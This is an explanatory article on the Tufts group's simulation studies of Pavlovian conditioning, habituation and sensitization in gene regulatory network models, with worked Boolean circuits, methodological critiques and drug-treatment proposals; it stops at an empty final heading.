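# Learning and Pavlovian memory in gene regulatory network models: the studies from the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts

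## How a gene network with fixed wiring can remember

A gene regulatory network (GRN) is a set of genes that switch one another on or off through their products. Some genes code for proteins that bind to the DNA beside other genes and raise or lower the rate at which the cell reads them. Those genes may in turn act on others, including the ones that acted on them. Such networks control the development of embryos and much of the routine activity of adult cells, and biologists have modelled many of them mathematically. Since 2021, Surama Biswas, Santosh Manicka, Michael Levin and colleagues at the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University have reported that these models show behaviours that psychologists study in animals. A model can come to respond to a signal that had no effect on it before, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell, and its responses can shrink or grow when a stimulus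 repeats, all while its equations and connections stay the same. Almost all of this evidence comes from computer simulation, so "network" below means a model of one, except where the text names living cells.

### Boolean models, ODE models and attractors

In a network model, nodes represent genes, proteins or other molecules, and links represent their influences on one another. In a Boolean model, each node is either on or off, and a logical rule determines its next value from the current values of the nodes that act on it. The Tufts group updates all the nodes together at each step. A network of *n* nodes has 2ⁿ possible states. Because that number is finite and the rules are deterministic, the network must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. The state or cycle of states it settles into is called an attractor. Many networks have more than one attractor,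 and the starting state determines which one the network reaches. All the starting states that lead to a given attractor form its basin of attraction.

An ODE model replaces on and off with amounts that change continuously, according to ordinary differential equations. Each equation gives the rate at which the amount of one node rises or falls. A protein M that promotes its own production makes a useful example:

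dM/dt = *f*(M) − *k*M + *I*

Here *f*(M) is the rate of production, which climbs steeply as M accumulates and then levels off, *k*M is the loss of M through breakdown, and *I* is any outside input. Sorek, Balaban and Loewenstein (2013), in *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds*, built a model of learning on an equation of this form. Positive feedback with saturation can give M two stable levels, one low and one high, with an unstable level between them. If M starts low and a pulse of *I* lifts it above the unstable level, M continues to the high level and stays there after *I* returns to zero. This dependence on past inputs is called hysteresis, and a system with two stable states is called bistable.

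Cell biologists were calling this memory well before the Tufts studies. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* describes cellular memory as a continued response to a transient stimulus and links it closely to bistability. Engineers have also built circuits of this type in living bacteria. *Synthetic biology routes to bio-artificial intelligence* describes one called the genetic toggle switch, in which two genes each make a protein that shuts the other gene off. A strong enough pulse of one signal leaves the first gene on and the second off, and a pulse of a different signal reverses this. Learning an association requires more than remembering one event, because the circuit has to register that two events happened together.

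### Pavlov's terms and the Tufts definition of memory

In the textbook version of Pavlov's experiment, a dog salivates when it smells food but not when it hears a bell. The smell is the unconditioned stimulus (UCS), salivation is the response (R), and the bell is a neutral stimulus (NS). After the dog has smelled the food and heard the bell together several times, the bell alone makes it salivate and has become a conditioned stimulus (CS).

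*Methods For Modulating The Function Of Biological Regulatory Networks* (Levin and Biswas, 2022), a patent application that reproduces a manuscript of the group's 2021 study, applies these terms to networks. The experimenter picks three nodes, one of which, R, is the readout. To apply a stimulus, the experimenter clamps a node, holding it at a chosen value for a time, and then releases it. A node that changes R when clamped can serve as the UCS, and one that doesn't can serve as the NS. Training is a sequence of clamps and releases. If clamping the NS node changes R after training, that node has become a CS. Roles depend on the test, so the same gene may be the UCS in one test and the response in another.

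The group defines memory functionally. In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) say that a system has memory when past experience specifically modulates its future behaviour, whatever the system is made of. In other words, a passing stimulus leaves a lasting change in response. Levin and Biswas also give a narrower, formal definition, in which the stimulus activates the response and the response stays active after the stimulus has gone. A node that simply sticks in the "on" position meets the formal definition, but Pavlov's dog meets only the broad one because it stops salivating between trials.

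The definition doesn't mention connections, which are central to the usual account of memory in brains. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (Fernando, Liekens and colleagues, 2008) describes the memory trace in animals with nervous systems as a change in the connections between cells, for example in the strength of synapses. Gene networks can also hold memories in their connections, but these take generations to form. *Phenotypes to remember* (Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of a population of 100 individuals, each with 100 genes, in environments that kept changing. Mutation altered the strengths of the regulatory links, selection kept the best versions, and the altered links stored what the population retained of past body forms. The Tufts group proposes a memory that forms within one run of one network, without changing any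 of the links. The abstract in the patent application mentions a network's ability "to change its structure", but this wording is loose, since the simulations change only the values of the nodes.

### A worked circuit

A Boolean circuit with four nodes is enough to show how this can happen. UCS and NS are inputs, off unless the experimenter clamps them on. The other two nodes follow fixed rules:

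- M becomes "M or (UCS and NS)"
- R becomes "UCS or (M and NS)"

Levin and Biswas illustrate conditioning with a circuit of this kind, in which M stands for memory. All nodes are off at the start. Each row of the table shows one phase of the experiment, and the circuit settles within one update in each phase.

| Phase | UCS | NS | M becomes | R becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS alone | off | on | off or (off and on) = **off** | off or (off and on) = **off** |
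| UCS alone | on | off | off or (on and off) = **off** | on or (off and off) = **on** |
| Pairing | on | on | off or (on and on) = **on** | on or (off and on) = **on** |
| Rest | off | off | on or (off and off) = **on** | off or (on and off) = **off** |
| NS alone again | off | on | on or (off and on) = **on** | off or (on and on) = **on** |

NS appears alone twice, with identical inputs, but R is off the first time and on the second solely because M has changed. Only the pairing can switch M on, and M then stays on because it appears in its own rule. This is the Boolean counterpart of the protein that promotes its own production.

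During the rest, R is off, as it was at the start, so watching R alone would not reveal that the circuit has changed state. When both inputs are off, the circuit has two attractors, one with M off and one with M on, and the pairing moved it from the first to the second. The rules stayed the same, but the rule for R reduces to "UCS" when M is off and to "UCS or NS" when M is on. The wiring always included a path from NS to R, but NS could not turn R on by itself until the pairing turned M on.

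The circuit needs only one pairing, where Pavlov's dogs needed several, and it can't unlearn. M's update rule has the form "M or anything", so once M is on, no sequence of UCS and NS will turn it off unless an experimenter clamps M itself. Pavlov's dogs, however, stopped salivating if the bell rang often enough without food, which psychologists call extinction.

### Models before 2021

Several groups had designed chemical or genetic systems with associative behaviour before the Tufts studies began. In *Associative learning in biochemical networks* (2007), Ghandi, Ashkenasy and Tannenbaum modelled a gene-free chemostat, a tank with a constant flow through it. It contains two kinds of self-copying molecule, A and B, each of which needs its own growth factor to copy itself. A and B can also join into a compound, A–B, which the model assumes can copy itself with either growth factor alone. In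 the simulation, the tank receives both factors until it reaches a steady state, then neither for a while, and then only A's factor. The amount of B then rises for a time before falling to zero. If A and B cannot join, the amount of B only falls.

The stock of joined molecules is therefore a record of the earlier joint feeding, and it fades over time. The model shows only that such memory is possible, and its result depends mostly on the assumption that one factor can copy the whole compound. Fernando and colleagues objected that the output called "B" in these results combines free B with the B inside the compound.

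One model is a gene circuit for a single bacterium, with concentrations and times in realistic units. Two input chemicals stand for smell and bell, and a protein *p* is the response. Each input can trigger production of *p* only if its own "weight" molecule is present. The cell always makes some of the smell's weight molecule but starts with none of the bell's, which it makes only when both *p* and the bell chemical are present. At first, the bell alone has no effect because there is no *p*. When smell and bell come together, the smell triggers production of *p*, and the cell makes a lot of the bell's weight molecule. Afterwards, the bell can trigger production of *p* without the smell. This is a chemical version of Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when its input and output are active together.

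In the simulation, after one 20-minute pulse of bell and food together, the bell alone could still trigger the response more than eight hours later. The association lasted about 10.5 hours, by which time the bell's weight molecule had decayed almost to the level below which the bell has no effect. A real bacterium would have divided before then, perhaps passing some of the molecule to its offspring. This memory fades gradually, whereas M in the worked circuit stays on once it is switched on. Fernando and colleagues list extinction among the circuit's properties, but their equations imply that ringing the bell without food should strengthen the association, because a bell that still works produces *p*, which produces more of the bell's weight molecule. They proposed a way to build the circuit in *Escherichia coli* from plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome,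 but the paper reports only a design and simulations, not learning in living cells.

The model by Sorek and colleagues comes closest to the worked circuit. Its response protein appears when the UCS is present, or when the neutral stimulus (NS) is present and a bistable protein M is high. M goes high when the two stimuli coincide. The difference is that the UCS without the NS pushes M back down, which lets the circuit unlearn. The Boolean rule for M becomes "(UCS and NS) or (M and not UCS)", so M keeps its value while the UCS is absent and takes the value of the NS while the UCS is present.

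Sorek and colleagues also added random noise, which makes repetition matter. A stimulus makes M much more likely to flip, because the rate of flipping depends exponentially on the height of the barrier between the two stable levels, but it does not guarantee a flip. In the run they show, M went high at the third pairing and dropped back at the fourth presentation of the UCS alone. This still differs from Pavlov's extinction, in which the bell without food undoes the learning. In the model, M holds its value for long periods when the UCS is absent.

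Their larger aim was to design circuits that can learn more than a single association fixed in advance. In the extended version, a stimulus is a pattern across many receptors, each with its own bistable element, called a "pseudo-synapse". A single cell can then store several arbitrary and overlapping associations. The number of associations it can store grows with the square root of the number of bistable elements, so storing twice as many requires four times as many elements. In a population of identical cells, the number of associations grows in direct proportion to the number of elements, even if the cells never communicate.

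In each of these cases the modellers chose the behaviour they wanted and built a mechanism to produce it. Their work shows that a chemical or genetic system could in principle learn an association, but not whether any network that evolved has the necessary parts in the right places. The Tufts group therefore searched existing models, using 35 Boolean models from the public repository Cell Collective for the 2021 study and 35 ODE models from another repository, BioModels, for the 2022 study. It tested their nodes in the roles of UCS, NS and R. Other researchers had built these models to describe particular processes, such as the cell cycle or the specialization of immune cells, so any association found in them was not designed in. Whether the living pathway behaves the same way still depends on how well the model describes it.

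## Associative conditioning and the other kinds of memory found in the models

The Tufts group searched each published model for memory by trying every way of assigning three different nodes to the roles of food (UCS), bell (NS) and saliva (R). A model with *N* nodes has *N*(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2) such assignments, or 720 for a network of 10 nodes and 13,800 for one of 25. A program runs the same tests on each assignment and counts how many show each kind of memory.

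### The test

Biswas, Manicka, Erik Hoel and Levin devised the procedure for their 2021 survey of Boolean models, and Levin and Biswas reproduce it in their patent application. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with every node off and run the model for 500 updates, so that it settles into an attractor.
2. Pretest the assignment. Clamping the UCS node must change R, and clamping the NS node must not. The program drops any assignment that fails.
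3. Train the model by flipping the UCS node, or the UCS and NS nodes together, and holding them there for a set number of updates.
4. Release the nodes and let the model run.
5. Flip and clamp the NS node alone, and record whether R changes.
6. Release the NS node and record R once more.

The program flips a node from its current state, so a stimulus can silence a gene as well as activate it. Training is one long clamp rather than a series of trials. The group used only networks of 25 nodes or fewer because larger ones could take more than 500 updates to settle.

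Nodes in an ODE model take continuous values, so a stimulus can't flip them to an opposite state. For their 2022 survey, Biswas and colleagues therefore ran each model undisturbed and recorded the highest and lowest level each node reached. A stimulus then holds a node at 100 times its highest level or a hundredth of its lowest. The response node, R, counts as responding if its average level during the stimulus is double, or half, its average in the rest period just before.

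### Five kinds of memory

The kinds of memory differ in what the program clamps during training and in what it looks for afterwards.

| Kind of memory | Nodes clamped in training | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|
| UCS-based | UCS | R changes and stays changed after release |
| Pairing | UCS and NS together | R changes and stays changed after release |
| Transfer | UCS | NS alone now changes R |
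| Associative | UCS and NS together | NS alone now changes R |
| Consolidation | UCS and NS together | NS alone has no effect at first, but R responds after a further delay |

In the test for UCS-based memory, the program releases the UCS node but does not check that the node returns to its earlier state. If the node sustains itself once switched on, R may stay on, and the network may pass the test, simply because the stimulus never ended.

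The 2021 survey also divides associative memory into two types according to what happens at step 6. The memory is "long recall" if R stays changed after the NS node is released, and "short recall" if R reverts. However, a figure caption in the manuscript defines long recall as a permanent conversion of the neutral stimulus into a conditioned one, and short recall as a temporary conversion. The two definitions can classify the same circuit differently. In the four-node circuit with the memory node M, the association is permanent, but R turns off as soon as NS does. The written procedure would class that circuit as short recall because it tests whether R outlasts the conditioned stimulus, not how long the association lasts.

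### What the searches found

According to the manuscript in the patent application, 32 of the 35 Boolean models had at least one kind of memory. The other three describe the cell cycle of a plant, the cell cycle of budding yeast, and iron uptake by a mould. No assignment in these three passed the pretest, and the group scored them as having no memory. Every model the group could test therefore had some memory. UCS-based memory was the most common kind, followed by transfer memory.

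Associative memory was rare. The manuscript's text lists five models that had it: neuroblastoma (a childhood cancer), CD4+ T cells, B cells, the development of the human gonads, and the response to DNA damage in Fanconi anaemia. A figure caption gives the number as two, and another figure in the application shows associative memory in a model of the mammalian cell cycle, which is not among the five. Five is the better-supported count for the survey because the text names the models and repeats the number in its discussion.

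The neuroblastoma model had the most associative memory. In one example, the gene WEE1 is the UCS, PP2A is the response and TPX2 is the neutral stimulus. At first, activating WEE1 switches PP2A on, but activating TPX2 does not. After the program activates WEE1 and TPX2 together, TPX2 can switch PP2A on by itself. TPX2 served as the conditioned stimulus in many other assignments, with various genes as UCS and response. This memory is a prediction from a Boolean diagram of the pathway, and Levin and Biswas leave tests on neuroblastoma cells to future work.

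The 2022 survey extended the search to models of proteins and metabolites as well as genes. According to its results section, all but four of the 35 ODE models had memory, and three of those four had fewer than four nodes. The discussion says that all the models had some memory, but the results section is more reliable because it identifies the four exceptions by number. Thirty models had UCS-based memory.

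A positive result in that survey can be hard to interpret, as one model of MAPK shows. MAPK is a signalling protein that can carry no phosphate groups, one (Mp) or two (Mpp). Only two of the model's six assignments passed the pretest. In one, the program held Mpp at 100 times its maximum and then released it, and Mp kept rising instead of returning to its earlier level. Biswas and colleagues count this as a memory and suggest that positive feedback may explain it, as it does in an electronic latch.

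The paper does not discuss a simpler possible explanation. Adding or removing phosphate only turns one form of the protein into another, so the total stays constant unless the model also includes production and breakdown. Without those, clamping Mpp at 100 times its maximum would add a large amount of protein that never leaves, which alone could keep Mp high. The other assignment gives some evidence against this, because the program held Mp down, which should have drained protein from the model, and yet Mpp recovered afterwards.

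In the 2021 survey, models of vertebrates showed more memory than models of invertebrates. Whether over half of a network's usable assignments showed memory predicted the correct group 80% of the time. The 2022 survey compared categories from bacteria to mammals and found no such pattern. The earlier difference may reflect the particular models in Cell Collective.

### Dose, noise and time

Biswas and colleagues repeated the training with weaker stimuli, at 10 and 50 times baseline instead of 100. The number of memories stayed the same in 52% of the models. One model in ten lost some, and four gained 50% more, perhaps because the strongest stimulus had overwhelmed them. The researchers find this encouraging for drug treatment, but even the weakest stimulus was a tenfold increase, so the test does not cover a drug that doubles or halves a gene's activity.

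When random noise was added throughout the simulation, 83% of the models kept their memories. The number of memories rose by 20% on average, and associative memory increased the most. Four models with a marked increase all contain oscillators, such as a plant's daily clock. The authors suggest that noise may help oscillating networks remember, although other oscillators in the survey showed no such gain. Some of the extra memories could be false positives, because the criterion compares two averages, and noise or a shift in the timing of an oscillation can change an average without any training. Running the same noisy models untrained would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't describe such a run.

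According to the abstract, most memories do not decay over long periods, but the evidence for this covers only UCS-based memory. The group checked R again after 10 and 100 times the original waiting period. Of the 30 models with UCS-based memory, 12 lost more than half of it, and eight of those lost all of it. In this survey, the group did not test how long an association lasts.

### Two memories in one network

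The group tested whether a network that holds one association would lose it on learning another. It took pairs of memories already found separately in the same model and trained them either one after the other or at the same time. Pairs of UCS-based memories often survived both kinds of training. Every model, biological or random, lost both associative memories when they were trained in succession. With simultaneous training, two biological models kept both associations in some assignments, as did about half of the random networks. Random networks were also better at holding one UCS-based and one associative memory together.

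Biswas and colleagues suggest that evolution has specialized biological networks for particular functions, leaving little room for extra memories. The loss of the second association is more puzzling than the loss of the first, because no later training could have overwritten it. It formed when training began from the model's initial state but failed when training began from the state left by the first training. This suggests that an association found by the search may hold only for one starting state, and a living cell would rarely be in exactly that state when treatment began.

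Unlike the circuit by Sorek and colleagues, the surveyed models were not designed to store several associations. A further stimulus easily wipes out a memory, but this may be useful. The later paper *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* describes a method for finding stimuli that erase a chosen memory while leaving the connections in place.

### Whether the pairing matters

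An animal that has just had several electric shocks may jump at a tone it previously ignored, even if the tone never accompanied a shock. Psychologists call this pseudo-conditioning. The shocks have made the animal more responsive in general, but it has learned nothing about the tone. Experimenters rule out pseudo-conditioning with comparison groups that receive either the shocks alone or the shocks and tones at separate times.

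Transfer memory is the network version of pseudo-conditioning, since the UCS alone makes the neutral stimulus effective. Changing the rule for M in the four-node circuit to "M or UCS" produces it, because the UCS then switches M on by itself, and NS can then activate R. Paired training would have the same result because it includes the UCS, so the circuit would pass the test for associative memory in step 5 even though the pairing contributes nothing.

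The 2021 survey dealt with this problem by treating transfer and associative memory as mutually exclusive. The claims in the patent application describe an order of testing that would keep them separate, in which the model is first trained with the UCS alone and goes on to paired training only if the neutral stimulus still has no effect. If the program followed that order, WEE1 alone could not have made TPX2 effective in the neuroblastoma example. Excluding cases of transfer also helps to explain why associative memory was so rare. The 2022 survey drew on the same set of tests and may have kept this rule, but its methods define associative memory without it. Read literally, that definition allows one assignment to count as both kinds.

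Neither survey describes a control in which the network receives both stimuli at separate times. The 2021 manuscript cites Robert Rescorla's 1967 paper on control procedures in Pavlovian conditioning, which argued that the proper comparison is with stimuli that occur independently of each other. The gap matters because a circuit can pass all the group's tests without needing the stimuli to coincide. The following circuit, constructed here for illustration, adds one node, K, to the four-node circuit:

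- K becomes "K or NS"
- M becomes "M or (UCS and K)"
- R becomes "UCS or (M and NS)"

The neutral stimulus (NS) alone does not activate R, so it passes the pretest. Training with the unconditioned stimulus (UCS) alone leaves both K and M off, so it produces no transfer memory. Paired training switches on K and then M, after which NS activates R, and the program would record an associative memory. But the circuit would reach the same state if the UCS came a thousand updates after NS, because K stays on in between. The memory therefore requires the two stimuli to occur in that order, but not close together. It is unknown how many of the reported associations are of this type, and an unpaired control would be easy to add to the simulations.

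The program also checks only whether R changes in step 5, not in which direction. In the Boolean procedure as written, a neutral stimulus that came to switch R off would count as conditioned even if the UCS had switched R on.

### Comparisons with random networks

If random networks had as much memory as biological ones, memory would be a general property of networks with feedback and would need no special explanation. Both surveys concluded that biological networks differ from random ones, but they used different kinds of random network for the comparison.

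In 2021 the group made 100 randomized versions of each Boolean model, for a total of 3,500. Each version kept the original number of nodes and the number of inputs to each node, but the program randomly chose which nodes supplied those inputs and which logical rule combined them. Biological models generally had more memory than their randomized versions. The group also generated 500 random Boolean networks from scratch, with 5 to 25 nodes. Those with fewer than 15 nodes had only UCS-based and transfer memory, while the larger ones produced every kind. Since random wiring can produce associative memory, the comparison is about how often it occurs.

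The researchers infer that evolution has favoured networks with memory, either directly or because memory comes with some other useful trait. But the way the models were built may explain some of the difference between them and the random networks. Modellers often build a Boolean model to explain how a cell settles into one of several stable types, so they write rules that produce several attractors, whereas random rules are not chosen for this purpose. The comparison also changes the wiring and the rules together, so it cannot show which of them accounts for the difference.

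For the 2022 survey, Biswas and colleagues generated 500 random networks from a standard equation for gene circuits:

*e*ᵢ(*t* + Δ*t*) = (Δ*t*/τᵢ) *f*(Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ*e*ⱼ + βᵢ) + (1 − Δ*t*/τᵢ) *e*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *e*ᵢ is the level of gene *i*, ωᵢⱼ is the strength of gene *j*'s influence on gene *i*, βᵢ sets gene *i*'s level without regulation, and τᵢ determines how quickly it responds. At each step, the gene's level moves a small part of the way towards the level determined by its inputs. The program drew ω, β and τ at random from ranges in the literature.

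The group chose this equation because such networks are easy to generate, simulate and test, and matched the random networks to the biological ones in size, number of links and several measures of the links' arrangement. They acknowledge that their biological set includes protein networks while the random set consists only of gene circuits. Matching the links does not remove that difference. The biological models use chemical rate laws, under which a substance can often accumulate without a fixed limit. In gene circuit models, *f* is usually an S-shaped function with a ceiling, and a gene already near its ceiling cannot double its level however strong the stimulus. Since a doubling of R is one of the two changes that count as a response, the form of the equation alone could lower the amount of memory in the random set. Shuffling the links or parameters of each biological model, as the group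 did in 2021, would have been a fairer test.

In one part of the 2022 survey, the group deleted one link at random and added another, repeated this five times, and measured how much memory was left. Biological models kept more of their memory than random networks did. The group attributes this robustness to evolution in changing environments. The robustness also implies that much of the memory does not depend on the exact wiring, so the form of the equations could explain more of it.

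The evidence that biological networks differ from random ones is weak for associative memory. The 2022 abstract says that random networks do not behave like biological ones, but according to the caption to the main comparison (which gives the number of random networks as 2,000 instead of 500), associative memory was the only kind that was not more common in the biological models. The 2021 survey is consistent with this, since its biological models differed from their randomized versions most often in UCS-based and transfer memory.

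## Habituation, sensitization and the proposals for drug treatment

With repeated use, some drugs lose their effect and others provoke increasingly strong reactions. In their 2022 paper, Biswas and colleagues proposed that gene and protein networks may cause some of these changes through habituation, in which a response shrinks as a stimulus repeats, or sensitization, in which it grows. A Boolean node is either on or off, so its response can't shrink or grow by degrees. The group therefore looked for both effects in the 35 ODE models it had already searched for memory.

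### Six stimulations

The test involves only two nodes, the UCS and the response, R. The program clamps the UCS node six times. The stimulations lengthen by 1,000 simulation steps each time, from 5,000 to 10,000. Between stimulations, the model runs freely for as long as the next stimulation will last. The program compares R's average level during each stimulation with its average during the one before. The pair of nodes shows habituation if the average falls by a factor of 1.5 every time, and sensitization if it rises by that factor every time.

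From a starting value of 100, the slowest decline that qualifies is 67, 44, 30, 20, 13, and the slowest rise is 150, 225, 338, 506, 759. The paper also describes the required fall as 50%, but dividing by 1.5 removes only a third. Halving would give 50, 25, 13, 6, 3. The methods section uses the factor of 1.5 for both effects, so the program probably did too.

Each stimulation is longer than the last, so the test does not separate the effect of repetition from that of longer exposure. If R produced one burst of fixed size per stimulation, its average would fall only because the program was averaging over a longer time. But that fall would be at most 17% from one stimulation to the next, which is too small to pass the test.

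The group reports habituation in 27 models and sensitization in 27. A model counts if even one pair of nodes shows the effect, and a 10-node model has 90 pairs to try. In the models with habituation, between 1% and 50% of pairs habituated. The range was the same for sensitization, but most models had only a few pairs that sensitized. The paper describes 27 of the 35 models as testable and reports habituation in all of them, but the methods section doesn't explain why the other eight were left out, so the denominator for habituation is unclear.

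In the paper's example of habituation, the stimulus clamps the UCS node far below its normal level. After release, the node doesn't return to its starting level, so the next clamp changes it less and R responds less. Biswas and colleagues compare this to hysteresis and suggest that such damping may protect cells from overstimulation. But the stimulus is what has weakened here, and R might respond as strongly as ever to a full-sized change in the UCS node.

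According to the main text, network properties alone do not explain habituation, because random networks very rarely showed it in more than 30% of their pairs. But according to the caption for the comparison with random networks, the two distributions did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.15). For sensitization, the difference was large and significant, and random networks showed it in fewer than 10% of pairs.

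The ceiling that usually limits gene levels in the random networks may explain this contrast. Sensitization requires R to increase at least 7.6-fold over the six stimulations, so R can meet this criterion only if it starts below about 13% of its ceiling. A response can fall towards zero in either kind of model, which would explain why habituation did not differ between them.

### Breaking stimuli

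The group next looked for stimuli that would undo habituation. The program stimulated a third node for 10,000 steps, let the model rest for as long, and then stimulated the UCS node twice more. If R no longer fell by the required amount between these two tests, the researchers counted the habituation as broken. Otherwise the program made up to two more attempts, the last with a different node. (Read literally, the methods section counts a continued fall as a break, but this is probably a slip, because the results section gives the opposite rule.)

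Breaking habituation worked for at least one pair in 17 of the 27 models with habituation. In some models it always worked, and in most it worked for 20–80% of pairs. The group broke sensitization in only 8 of 27 models, usually for fewer than 5% of pairs, and concluded that treatments for sensitization may need another approach. Habituation could also be broken every time in many random networks, perhaps because almost any stimulus disrupts them.

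The rule can count habituation as broken even when the response has not recovered. Suppose R has fallen from 100 to 13, and both tests after the breaking stimulus give 13. The rule counts this as a success because R has stopped falling, although a drug with that response would still have lost most of its effect. R might also have stopped falling without the breaking stimulus, because it had reached its lowest level or because the two tests are equally long. A control run in which the model was left unstimulated for the same time would show whether the stimulus made the difference, but the paper does not describe one.

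### The behavioural criteria for habituation

Psychologists listed the typical features of habituation in the 1960s and later revised the list. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) reviews the ten features on the current list and translates eight of them into mathematical conditions. Only a declining response and spontaneous recovery are necessary for habituation, and the other features occur in only some habituating systems.

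| Feature | Meaning | Test in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Declining response | The response falls with repetition and levels off | Decline tested, levelling off not |
| Spontaneous recovery | The response returns when the stimulus stops | Not tested |
| Potentiation | After several rounds of training and recovery, the decline is faster or deeper | Not tested |
| Frequency | More frequent stimuli cause a faster or deeper decline and a faster recovery | Not tested |
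| Strength | Weaker stimuli cause a faster or deeper decline | Not tested |
| Hidden accumulation | Further stimuli have effects, such as delaying recovery, even after the response has levelled off | Not tested |
| Specificity | A different stimulus still produces a response | Not tested |
| Dishabituation | Another stimulus restores the response to the original one | Partly, through breaking stimuli |
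| Habituation of dishabituation | The restoring stimulus loses its effect with repetition | Not tested |
| Long-term habituation | Some effects last for hours, days or weeks | Not tested |

The most serious omission is a test for spontaneous recovery, which distinguishes habituation from permanent damage or exhaustion and from a network that has moved permanently into another attractor. The rests between stimulations are not such a test, because the program never withholds the stimulus after R has declined and then checks whether R returns.

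Smart and colleagues show how little machinery habituation needs. Their minimal model has one memory variable, *x*, which rises with the input *u* and leaks away at a steady rate, and an output *y* that shrinks as *x* grows:

d*x*/d*t* = β*u* − α*x*

*y* = *u*/(1 + *xᴺ*)

A simplified version with *N* = 1 can be worked out by hand. Let each pulse of input add 1 to *x*, and let half of *x* leak away before the next pulse. Just before each of the six pulses, *x* is 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97, so the responses are 100, 67, 57, 53, 52 and 51. If the next pulse comes six intervals later, the response is back to 97. This system meets both necessary conditions but would fail the Tufts test at the third pulse, where its response drops by 14%, compared with 33% at the second. Since a network that never recovers can pass the test, the survey may have missed some habituating pairs and counted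 others that don't habituate in the psychologists' sense.

Molecular networks can come closer to meeting the standard definition of habituation. In a 2024 computer search described by Smart and colleagues, Eckert and co-workers found biochemically plausible circuits that combine several of its features. These circuits use negative feedback or a signal that activates a response and also suppresses it by another route.

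### Proposals for treatment

The patent application that Levin and Biswas filed on 18 January 2022 claims a method of treatment based on associative memory. A patient repeatedly takes a therapeutic drug together with an inert one until the inert drug produces the therapeutic response by itself. In one claim, the patient keeps taking the inert drug until it stops working, and in another, the patient takes a lower dose of the therapeutic drug after the pairing to reduce side effects. The claims cover cancer, metabolic disorders and developmental disorders, and some list the five networks in which the 2021 survey found associative memory.

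The description that accompanies the claims also proposes giving drugs in pulses instead of steadily, and using particular schedules of a drug or placebo to break resistance. It suggests that patients may respond differently to the same drug because their networks carry different memories.

In March 2026, a US patent examiner rejected all 14 treatment claims in the application by Levin and Biswas. The three remaining claims, on ways to detect memory in a network, were no longer under consideration. The examiner objected that the treatment claims cover practically any drug, disease and organism, while the application contains no working example of giving the two drugs to a subject. The examiner also objected that every repetition of the pairing includes the therapeutic drug, so no step shows that the inert drug works alone. The rejection was not final, so the applicant could respond, and the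 application was still pending in April 2026. The rejection concerns what the application discloses and is not evidence that the biology is wrong.

For the pairing to work in a patient, the two drugs must act on nodes that serve as UCS and neutral stimulus for the same response in the diseased cells, and those cells must start in a state that allows the association to form. The association must persist between doses, through cell division and despite other signals the cells receive. The side effects must not depend on the same response, or the inert drug would come to cause them too. Each simulation in the surveys used one long pairing, so the surveys do not show whether repeated pairing helps.

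A trial in patients would also have to rule out learning by the brain. Someone who has often taken an active pill together with an inert one might respond to the inert one alone through ordinary conditioning, without any memory in a gene network. Experiments on isolated cells would avoid this problem.

Pulsed dosing depends on the network recovering between doses, which the 2022 survey did not test. The disease must also not advance too far during the gaps. The habituation protocol is a pulsed schedule with rests, and R declined under it in 27 models. Biswas and colleagues did not compare this protocol with continuous stimulation, so their results don't show that pulses delay resistance.

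To restore a drug's effect with a breaking stimulus, doctors would need a second drug that acts on the right node without doing harm. They would also need to know which node that is in each patient. Pulsed dosing and breaking stimuli are both meant for resistance that lies in the current state of the network. Neither is likely to help if the tumour has acquired a resistance mutation or the patient's liver has begun to break the drug down faster.

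### Searching for ways to reset a network

A network with many nodes allows far too many possible interventions to try them all. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, including Levin, adapted a search method from robotics to this problem in *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* (2025). They took 30 ODE models from BioModels and, in each, chose pairs of nodes whose final levels would describe the network's end state. This gave 432 combinations of model and node pair, which they call systems. They call the steady states "goals" but do not mean that a network has purposes.

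Their "curiosity search" begins with random starting levels for all the nodes. It then picks a target end state, often one beyond those already reached, and finds the earlier run that came closest. It changes that run's starting levels slightly, runs the model again and stores the result. On average, this method found a wider range of end states in 290 runs than random search found in 900. In some systems, though, random search did equally well.

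The study concludes that most of these systems can reach a surprisingly wide range of steady states. This is partly because the group had discarded node pairs with fewer than four end states. The search also sets starting levels freely, and in a model without production and breakdown, this can change the steady state just by changing the total amount of a protein.

Etcheverry and colleagues generated 300 random networks, but none had enough end states to pass the same filter. They attribute this to the form of the gene-circuit equation. The 2022 survey used that type of equation for its random networks, which adds to the doubt about whether the survey compared them fairly with biological models.

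The medical example uses a model of RKIP and ERK, two proteins in a signalling pathway. The group labelled a region with high ERK and low RKIP "disease", because tumours often have this pattern, and labelled another region "healthy". Six of the ten most robust trajectories ended in the disease region. The researchers then searched for a schedule that clamped a third node, MEKPP, and changed its level every 10 seconds for 100 seconds. They found one that moved all six end states close to the healthy region, even when they disturbed the model with noise, sudden pushes and barriers. This shows that a temporary stimulus can produce a lasting reset in the model, but the labels describe only the levels of two proteins, not the health of a cell.

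In the reviews that *eLife* published alongside the paper, one reviewer objected that beating random search does not show that the method finds a network's true steady states. Etcheverry and colleagues responded by testing it on two simple models with known steady states. One model has a single steady state, and the other, a model of diabetes, has a healthy state and a diseased one. Their method found all three, although they acknowledged that random search usually succeeds on models this simple.

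The other reviewer found the evidence for the search method solid but the evidence for its applications incomplete. For the RKIP–ERK example, the reviewer asked whether the map of end states was necessary and suggested comparing the approach with other methods of control. Etcheverry and colleagues replied that they had used the map to identify the disease states from which the search for a treatment began. They did not add a comparison for this example, and the treatment search had used random sampling.

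They did add a comparison for a different application, the design of gene circuits that oscillate. In 5,000 trials each, curiosity search found 1,167 oscillating circuits, random search found 42, CMA-ES (an evolutionary algorithm) found one, and gradient descent found none. The reviewer's opinion of the applications did not change. In their final assessment, the editors called the evidence for the method "solid".

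### Evidence from living cells

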